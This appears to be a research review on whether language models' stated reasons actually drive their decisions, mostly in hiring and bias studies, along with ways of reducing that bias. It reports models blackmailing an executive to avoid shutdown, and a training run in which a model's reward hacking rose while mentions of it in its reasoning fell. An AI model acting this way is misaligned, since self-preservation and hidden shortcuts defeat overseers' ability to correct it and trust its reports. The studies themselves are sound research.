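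The researchers also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favored. In an illustrative test on one model, a probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But in two of the three models, probes could identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had rejected it, so information about the hint can be present without determining the answer.

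#### Moving the reasoning to a question without the hint

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether a model's written reasoning could pass on a hint's influence by itself. They asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, each 100 times with a hint that a professor favored a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

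They then pasted the first sentence of the reasoning under the same question without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the original reasoning they included, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

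The hint was no longer in the prompt, so its influence could only have come through the text. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning," a real attempt to work out the answer in which many small choices are biased in the same direction. For instance, the word "Wait," which these models often write before reconsidering a step, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

The experiment shows that the reasoning text can sway a model's answer, but not that the model needed to write it for the hint to have an effect. If the model had chosen B immediately and then written a persuasive argument for it, pasting that argument into a fresh copy of the model would also have led the copy toward B. The researchers also chose only reasoning that ended at the hinted answer. They could have compared its effect with that of transplanted reasoning that reached the same answer without a hint.

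The two studies make it unlikely that a model always decides before it reasons, or always reasons before it decides. A hint can make an answer more likely before the reasoning starts, and the reasoning can then make it more likely still. Kunda describes something similar in human motivated reasoning, where people who want a conclusion still have to find a case for it and sometimes fail. Hints usually fail too. Macar and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than 80% didn't change the model's response.

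### Three roles for a stated reason

Suppose a model rejects a white man because he is overqualified, but interviews a Black woman with the same résumé. The reason can play one of three roles, depending on the answers to two questions:

| Role of the reason | Does the name affect how often the model gives it? | Does it affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cause | No | Yes |
| Carrier of the name's influence | Yes | Yes |
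| Idle | Either | No |

If the reason is an independent cause, it comes up equally often for both applicants and lowers both applicants' chances, so some other factor must explain the gap between them. If the reason is a carrier, the name makes the model more likely to call one applicant overqualified, which lowers that applicant's chances. If the reason is idle, the model would have made the same decision without it.

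The distinction also matters when comparing models with people. Constructed criteria would be carriers, because the evaluator's preference changes what the job seems to require, and the new requirement then affects the choice. An excuse made up after the decision would be idle, because it comes too late to affect the choice, and casuistry could involve either kind of reason.

A numerical example shows how a legitimate reason can carry a bias. Suppose the model calls the white man overqualified in 60% of its assessments and the Black woman in 40%. When it writes this, the chance of an interview is 30%, and when it doesn't, the chance is 70%. The chances of an interview are then:

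- white man: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%
- Black woman: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 54%

The 8-point gap is the difference in how often the model gives the reason (20 points) multiplied by the reason's effect (40 points). If the actual gap were 10 points, 80% of the name's influence would operate through the reason and 20% through something else. A reader who checked any single assessment would find a relevant reason that had affected the decision.

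### Tracing a name through the reasoning

Macar and colleagues applied this approach to hiring. They reused Karvonen and Marks's interview prompts for a mid-level IT job, in which the candidates' names suggested a Black or white man or woman. They chose the model Qwen3-8B because its decisions varied when they repeated the same prompt. They selected eight prompts on which its decisions often varied, and on average it recommended an interview 46% of the time.

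For each résumé and each version of the name, the researchers generated 500 pieces of reasoning. They then went back to every sentence and had the model write the rest again from that point. If the model recommends an interview in 50% of continuations that start just before a sentence and 35% of those that start just after it, the sentence lowers the chance of an interview by 15 percentage points. One continuation per sentence is far too few to measure this, so the researchers grouped similar sentences and averaged across each group. Before grouping them, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words so that the groups wouldn't simply reflect the candidate's race or gender.

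Calling a candidate overqualified was one of the most common ways the model made a rejection more likely. Mentioning facts unrelated to the job often did the same, even harmless ones such as speaking both English and Spanish. These reasons affected the model's decisions, which changed after it wrote them.

The name also affected which reasons appeared. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to be more common for Black women, and sentences that hurt a candidate tended to be more common for white men. This matches the direction of the bias Karvonen and Marks found. But the correlation between a sentence's effect and how unequally it appeared was only .25, so the effect accounted for about 6% of the variation.

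In a separate statistical analysis, Macar and colleagues estimated that the sentences mediated 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men, averaged over the eight prompts. The result was statistically significant for five of them. Taken at face value, this means that most of the name's influence passed through reasons the model wrote down, even though models almost never cite race or gender.

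The 77.5% figure may be too high. The researchers point out that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning has already settled it. Their resampling method correctly treats such a sentence as unimportant, but the analysis behind the 77.5% considered only whether each kind of sentence appeared. If some kinds included announcements of the decision, those announcements would seem to carry the name's influence when they only repeated the result.

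The experiment is the best evidence so far that a model's reasons can carry a demographic bias into its hiring decisions. It doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers picked one small model and eight close decisions. This analysis also compared Black women with white men, so it can't separate the effects of race and gender.

#### Reasons that make no difference

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues found stated reasons that did not appear to affect the model's decision. They placed each of four models in a fictional company that was about to shut the model down, and gave it access to emails revealing an executive's affair. Some of the reasoning that ended in blackmail included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

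When the researchers rewrote the model's reasoning from the sentence about survival onward and kept only versions in which the idea never returned, the model's behavior hardly changed. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The model may still have blackmailed the executive to survive, since a goal could affect its behavior without depending on a sentence that states it.

The measured effect of a stated reason also depends on how researchers change the text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail, the effect was usually close to zero, and the model often ignored them or wrote something that overrode them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A researcher who deletes or rewrites a reason by hand might therefore wrongly conclude that it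 didn't affect the decision.

### Giving a rejected candidate what it lacked

Another way to test a reason is to change the facts behind it. If a model says it rejected a candidate for lacking a degree, it should be more willing to choose the same candidate with a degree. Rastogi (2026) tried this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, where the candidates were possible answers to factual questions about films and people, not job applicants.

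In one case, Rastogi gave Llama-3.1-8B short profiles of six films and asked which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then took a sentence about a director's death in 2010 from another film's profile, changed its subject to *The Hole in the Wall*, added it to the rejected profile, and asked again. The sentence was false, but it supplied the missing information. The model now chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season, the model kept its original choice.

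The reason seems to have mattered in this case, but the overall results were weaker. Rastogi ran the test three times, each with three models. The table counts only questions on which the two sentences had different effects:

| Run | Model chose the rejected candidate only after the missing fact | Only after the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 |
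| Original models, six options | 32 | 15 |

In every run, supplying the missing fact changed more choices than adding the irrelevant sentence did, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first run after correcting for 12 comparisons. In that run, which had about 380 usable questions, the fact changed roughly 5% more choices.

Even this difference may not be due to the stated reason. The irrelevant sentences read less naturally, and when Rastogi compared only the pairs most similar in naturalness, the effect in the first run was no longer significant. Where he added a sentence also mattered. In the run with six options, there were 36 cases where an irrelevant sentence led the model to switch to the edited option only when he added it to the rejected candidate's profile, and 9 where it did so only when he added it to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.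 The rejected candidate was often the model's second choice, so almost any change could have moved it into first place.

Some of the stated reasons were wrong. In about 32% of the specific rejections in a pilot test, the model listed as missing something that the profile contained. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions. His test measures what would change a second decision, and a new fact could reasonably change that decision even if its absence didn't cause the first one.

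#### A true reason can look idle

A reason can also fail this test even though it was a genuine ground for the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applied for public housing in the United States while it had assets above the legal limit and owned a home it could live in. Either fact disqualified the family. A model asked to explain the denial correctly cited the assets, but if the family reduced them and applied again, it would still be ineligible because it owned the home.

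In this study, fixed rules made the decisions and language models only explained them, so Arunkumar could calculate exactly which changes would reverse a denial. He tested 20 models on seven sets of rules. In six of the seven sets, when a request failed for two or more independent reasons, fixing only one of them almost never reversed the denial.

The same problem would arise with a job applicant who lacked both a degree and experience. If adding only the degree didn't change the decision, a researcher might conclude that the model had given the missing degree as an excuse. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would need to add the degree and the experience separately and then together. If only the combination led to an interview, both reasons could have been real.

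### New reasons for the same verdict

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied models that judge writing rather than job applicants. They compared the models' explanations in cases where the decision stayed the same, so differences between the explanations can't be due to a change in the decision.

Five small models compared two summaries of a document and explained which was better. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries, which had the same content in different words. The researchers sometimes labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. They also tried swapping the labels and adding impressive-looking badges that conveyed no information.

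The misleading labels the researchers added changed the explanations substantially, even when the verdict stayed the same. In those cases, the new explanations didn't change the outcome, though they could have brought the model closer to a different one. The share of explanations with language that matched the label was about 43% in one model, 25% to 35% in another, and no more than about 10% in the other three. Most of the rewriting in those three may have been ordinary variation in wording rather than justification for what the label suggested.

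The size of the change is also hard to interpret. On the researchers' scale, identical explanations score 0 and unrelated ones should score about 0.5, but when the researchers changed the labels, they report averages of 0.75 to 0.81. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should not differ more than unrelated texts do. When they instead lengthened one summary with redundant text, the scores were only 0.14 to 0.18. They report no margins of error.

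The verdicts were easy to influence. When the models judged the summaries under reversed labels and then learned the correct labels, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. The study deliberately used near-ties, so a weak cue was enough to decide them. It didn't ask the models to say how much each quality of a summary should count, so it can't show whether they changed their criteria.

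### Training a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

Models may also leave out an influence because training discourages them from writing about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not used for any released model. The run penalized reward hacking, which means earning a high score without properly doing the task, and this penalty affected the model's written reasoning.

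During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training there were about 126 at the end. The model disclosed about 80 of those in its reasoning, down from about 89, and left out about 46, up from about 11. It still disclosed most of its shortcuts, but someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a slight decline in shortcuts while the total rose.

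Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

The penalty in Google's run resembles the social and legal norms that stop people from naming race or gender as a reason. A lawyer who strikes a juror because of race will lose the strike by saying so, but may keep it by citing the juror's job instead. Forbidding a reason can therefore reduce how often people state it more than how often they act on it. The penalty likewise made shortcuts less visible without making them less common.

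But a model's silence may have a very different cause from that of a lawyer who knows race mattered and decides to hide it. Training can make certain words less likely without giving the model any intention to conceal. Models can also leave out their reasons without having been penalized for stating them. Young describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models learned during training to exploit hints that earned them rewards, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded only the results, so it did little to encourage the models to explain how they got them.

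It is also unclear whether any of this explains why models rarely mention race or gender in hiring. Their developers may have trained them to avoid such comments, or the models may have learned from human writing that professional assessments don't contain them. Google's run involved shortcuts on training tasks, not discrimination, but it gives developers a reason to be careful about how they respond to biased reasoning. Penalizing a hiring model whenever it mentions an applicant's race might remove the evidence of bias from its reasoning while leaving its decisions just as biased.

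## Does fixing the criteria in advance stop the bias?

Fixing the criteria in advance can stop the bias if the criteria are specific and nobody chose them with a candidate in mind. In Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment, men did not favor the male applicant when they had to say which criteria mattered before reading about him. Later research suggests that people do better with a clear rule someone gives them than with one they write themselves. With language models, researchers have had more success hiding an applicant's race or gender than telling the model to ignore it.

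### The commitment experiment

Uhlmann and Cohen recruited 117 visitors to a beach and a town fair to evaluate a man or a woman applying for police chief. Half rated the importance of each trait before they read about the applicant, and the others read about the applicant first. These are the men's average hiring ratings:

| | Male applicant | Female applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 6.06 | 4.53 | +1.53 |
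| Commitment | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

Commitment lowered the man's rating by about a point and raised the woman's by almost as much.

In the first two experiments, criteria and preferences shifted together, but evaluators might have preferred the man regardless of the criteria and then described the job to match. If so, fixing the criteria in advance should not have changed whom they wanted to hire. But doing so eliminated the preference for the man, so shifting the criteria probably helped cause the discrimination. This fits Kunda's view that people tend to give up a conclusion they can't justify.

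But rating the traits first may have worked in another way, by making the men think more carefully, or pay more attention to the credentials and less to the applicant's gender.

The experiment also used only one set of credentials, so it couldn't show that uncommitted men would have changed their criteria if the credentials had been different. The key result had a p value of .04 and appeared only among men. Dividing the 117 participants by commitment, the applicant's gender and their own gender leaves about 15 in each group. Even if the true effect were as large as the observed one, an identical experiment would reach significance only slightly more than half the time. Male evaluators slightly favored the woman in the 2020 replication of the police chief study, so a repeat of this experiment today might find no preference for the man that committing to criteria could remove.

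### A contest between 30 remedies

Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*. They invited researchers to submit short exercises for reducing bias, then tried 30 of them on more than 20,000 participants over four rounds. Several exercises drew directly on Uhlmann and Cohen's work.

Participants accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an invented honor society. Each application included a photograph, two grade averages, an interview score and a rating of the recommendation letters. Half of the applicants were slightly better qualified when all four credentials counted equally, so every decision had a right answer. Without any exercise, participants got about two-thirds of the decisions right and were more lenient toward attractive applicants.

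The table shows second-round results for the exercises that involved a rule. The last column is the difference between the standards participants applied to less attractive and more attractive applicants, so zero means they applied the same standard to both.

| Rule | Who set it | Correct decisions | Bias toward attractive applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 0.12 |
| Accept anyone who meets two of three cutoffs | Researchers | 80.3% | 0.02 |
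| Accept anyone above average overall | Researchers | 73.7% | 0.01 |
| Accept anyone who meets two cutoffs, with leeway for those "reasonably close" | Researchers | 64.5% | 0.00 |
| Own rule, after estimating the average credentials | Participants | 67.4% | 0.04 |
| Own rule, using the most important credential | Participants | 65.0% | 0.06 |
| Own cutoffs, after learning the range of scores | Participants | 66.7% | 0.10 |

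The first two rules reduced bias and improved accuracy in every round. They also worked for people who said they had hiring experience. In a version that showed applicants' political party, participants favored applicants from their own party by 0.36 without a rule and by 0.07 with the two-of-three rule.

Rules that participants wrote themselves were less reliable. Estimating the averages first reduced the bias toward attractive applicants in three of the four rounds, but it didn't consistently improve accuracy. Setting cutoffs from the range of scores reduced bias in the first round but not in the second. In another exercise, setting a minimum for each of the four credentials had no significant effect on bias or accuracy.

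Roy and colleagues think the best rules worked because they were simple and directed attention to the credentials rather than the photograph. Both exercises also included practice with feedback, but that helped only a little without a rule, so it can't explain most of the improvement.

Simply warning people about irrelevant information did not significantly reduce the bias in either of two exercises. One told participants to focus on qualifications instead of faces. The other described how orchestras hold auditions behind screens and suggested that participants cover the photographs with a hand.

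The contest is strong evidence that a clear rule can reduce favoritism, but it doesn't show that the rules worked by stopping people from shifting their criteria. Participants may just have looked at the photographs less. The researchers also knew which applicants were better, so they could supply a rule that picked out most of them. Employers rarely know this in advance, and a poor rule would reject good candidates even if it were applied consistently.

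### Structured interviews and hidden names

In real hiring, structured interviews partly fix the criteria in advance. Interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against a prewritten guide. In a 1998 review of earlier studies, Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth found smaller gaps between Black and white applicants' scores in highly structured interviews than in loosely structured ones.

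But a scoring guide may not specify how to combine the scores. If the candidates have different strengths, an interviewer can still decide afterward which strength matters more. To prevent this, the employer must also set the weights in advance.

Hiding names leaves evaluators free to change their criteria but is meant to keep them from knowing whom a change would favor. This can backfire when evaluators would have used the information to help a disadvantaged group. In a French experiment that Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon published in 2015, employers who received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview minority candidates. The employers had volunteered for the program, so they may have been unusually willing to interview minorities when they could see the names.

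### How commitment can fail

An evaluator can follow a vague criterion and still choose a favorite. Many advertisements in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, for example, required "some experience". In the contest, the rule with leeway for applicants who were "reasonably close" removed the bias toward attractive applicants, but participants given this rule made more mistakes than those given no rule. Roy and colleagues calculated that a sensible reading of the rule would have produced about 70% correct decisions, so participants may have found it too ambiguous or complex to apply consistently.

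In Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment, participants committed to their criteria before they knew anything about the applicant. Commitment does not stop a committee that already has a favorite from setting the weights to suit that person. It would be safer for people who don't know the likely applicants to set the weights.

Criteria can also favor one group before anyone applies. The students surveyed by Moscatelli and colleagues demanded more of a woman than of a man for their teaching board, without seeing a candidate. Committing to those standards in advance would have preserved the bias. Automated systems can learn such criteria from data. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes an Amazon résumé-ranking model, reported in 2018, that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club."

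### Does a rubric help a language model?

The closest equivalent of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment would be to have a model write a scoring rubric before it sees any candidate, and to compare its demographic gaps with those of a model that writes no rubric. No published study appears to have done this. Several studies have given models criteria that the researchers chose, and their results show at least that having criteria isn't enough to remove bias.

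In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese audit, five models scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on the same four qualities. Résumés with women's names still scored 0.16 points higher overall than otherwise identical ones with men's names. The audit had no condition without the fixed qualities, so fixing them may have reduced a larger gap or had no effect.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found a similar problem with style. Seven models scored interview answers on a five-point rubric and marked candidates down for cautious or indirect phrasing. That could disadvantage any group that tends to speak this way, even if the model has no information about who belongs to it.

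Rubrics seem to help models notice credentials. In *Can AI Judge You?*, every model reliably detected extra qualifications when it had a rubric that listed them. But with this kind of rubric, a person still makes the final decision and may choose how much each qualification counts. The order of the criteria and small changes in wording can also alter a model's scores, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics.

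#### When the rubric doesn't say who wins

A rubric can list every criterion and still not determine a winner. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested whether models recognize this when comparing answers to simple tasks. They told six models which answer was better on each of five criteria. The models could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise, they had to call the result undetermined.

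With reasoning turned off, all six models handled every clear case correctly. But when the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. When a model chose the same option regardless of the order, that option was always better on more criteria, although the instructions had banned majority voting.

Models that could reason before judging broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't make up for a missing rule. When the rubric didn't specify any trade-offs, the much newer GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner in 29.8% of 400 conflicts without stating the trade-off it had made.

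The experiment shows that a model can fill a gap in a rubric without reporting it. In hiring, a preference for one group could influence how the model fills that gap. The experiment isn't evidence that models construct criteria to justify a preferred choice, since nothing in it gave them a reason to favor either answer.

Pan and colleagues suggest checking whether the same candidate wins under every weighting the rubric allows. In the example of A and B, A leads by 8*w* − 4, where *w* is the weight on education. If the employer says only that *w* should be between 0.4 and 0.6, A's lead could be anywhere from −0.8 to +0.8, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. Whoever chooses must then add another rule and should say what it is. If the employer instead sets a range of 0.55 to 0.7, A leads by 0.4 to 1.6 and wins under every permitted weight.

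### Telling a model to be fair

Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The instructions worked in simple tests but stopped working when the prompt included details about the company. Gaps then reached 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, company and instruction.

Asking for reasoning first also stopped working when the prompt limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. The two results are harder to compare for Claude, because Claude Sonnet 4 had rejected almost everyone and the researchers had to use an older version in the second test. Still, an employer can't assume a prompt that works in one setting will work in another.

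The Japanese audit also tested an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The instruction reduced the gap from 0.16 points to 0.14, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

Instructions to ignore information can even move a model further from the decision it would make without that information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the answers when the prompt stated the person's race and gender with the answers when it didn't. The table shows the average difference in log odds, a scale on which a difference of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by almost 4:

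| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction made the answers less like the blind ones. A large change in log odds doesn't always change the decision, since a model almost certain to say yes may only become more certain. The instructions also partly reduced the systematic gaps between groups, although both models still favored Black people under all three. The models seem to have adjusted their answers in response to the instructions without access to what those answers would otherwise have been.

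### Hiding the group from a model

Unlike a person, a model can get the answer it would have given without information about race or gender. Christian and Mazor let each of two models send the question, with race and gender removed, to a fresh copy of itself. When they supplied the blind copy's answer, both models usually followed it and no longer significantly favored any group.

The models were less reliable when they had to do this themselves. GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in 35% of cases when told to answer as if it didn't know, but never when told simply not to discriminate. Its questions to the copy sometimes included pronouns that revealed the person's gender. An employer would do better to remove the information before the model sees it.

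In the Japanese audit, removing names eliminated almost the entire gender gap. This was nearly inevitable, because the men's and women's prompts were identical without the names. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a privacy tag had replaced the name.

Real résumés contain other clues to a candidate's ethnicity and gender. The résumés in *Small Changes, Big Impact* had no names, but the models could often infer both from the languages, hobbies and volunteer work listed, and their decisions differed between groups. Removing every clue could also remove real credentials, such as fluency in a language the job requires.

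### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and gender inside the model, leaving the résumé unchanged. As a model reads text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers treated each activation as a point in space and looked for the direction that separated one group from another. At each layer, the edit works as follows:

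1. Give the model invented scenarios that differ in the person's race, and calculate the average activation for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole list to a length of 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average extends along *u*, which is called its projection. The midpoint between the two projections is *b*.
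4. When the model reads a real application, move every activation along *u* until its projection equals *b*.

The researchers repeated the first three steps for gender and edited both directions together. If *v* is an activation and *p* is its projection on *u*, the edit for one direction is:

new *v* = *v* − (*p* − *b*)*u*

Suppose an activation has a projection of 3 along *u* and the midpoint is 1. The edit subtracts 2*u*, which leaves a projection of 1. If a similar activation for the other group has a projection of −1, the edit adds 2*u*, which also brings it to 1. The two activations no longer differ along *u*, and their components at right angles to *u* are unchanged.

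Moving activations to the midpoint is less disruptive than setting the projection to zero, because the midpoint is closer to the model's normal values. Setting the projection to zero would be simpler, but in early tests it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced gaps of up to 11 percentage points to less than 1 point in most tests, and to less than 2.5 in all of them. It also reduced the preference for applicants affiliated with historically Black colleges, though the researchers had found the directions using scenarios that didn't involve colleges. The edit can therefore reduce the influence of clues that remain in the résumé when names are hidden.

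The edit usually reduced general ability only slightly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B, and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had shown little bias, the edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so employers can't apply it themselves to models such as Claude or GPT that they use over the internet. The researchers also tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women.

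A model could interview two groups at equal rates and still treat their credentials differently. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals affecting a model's hiring rate can differ between groups even when its decisions show no direct sign of this. Karvonen and Marks measured only the gap in interview rates, so we don't know whether their edited models would also give a man and a woman the same credit for the same degree.
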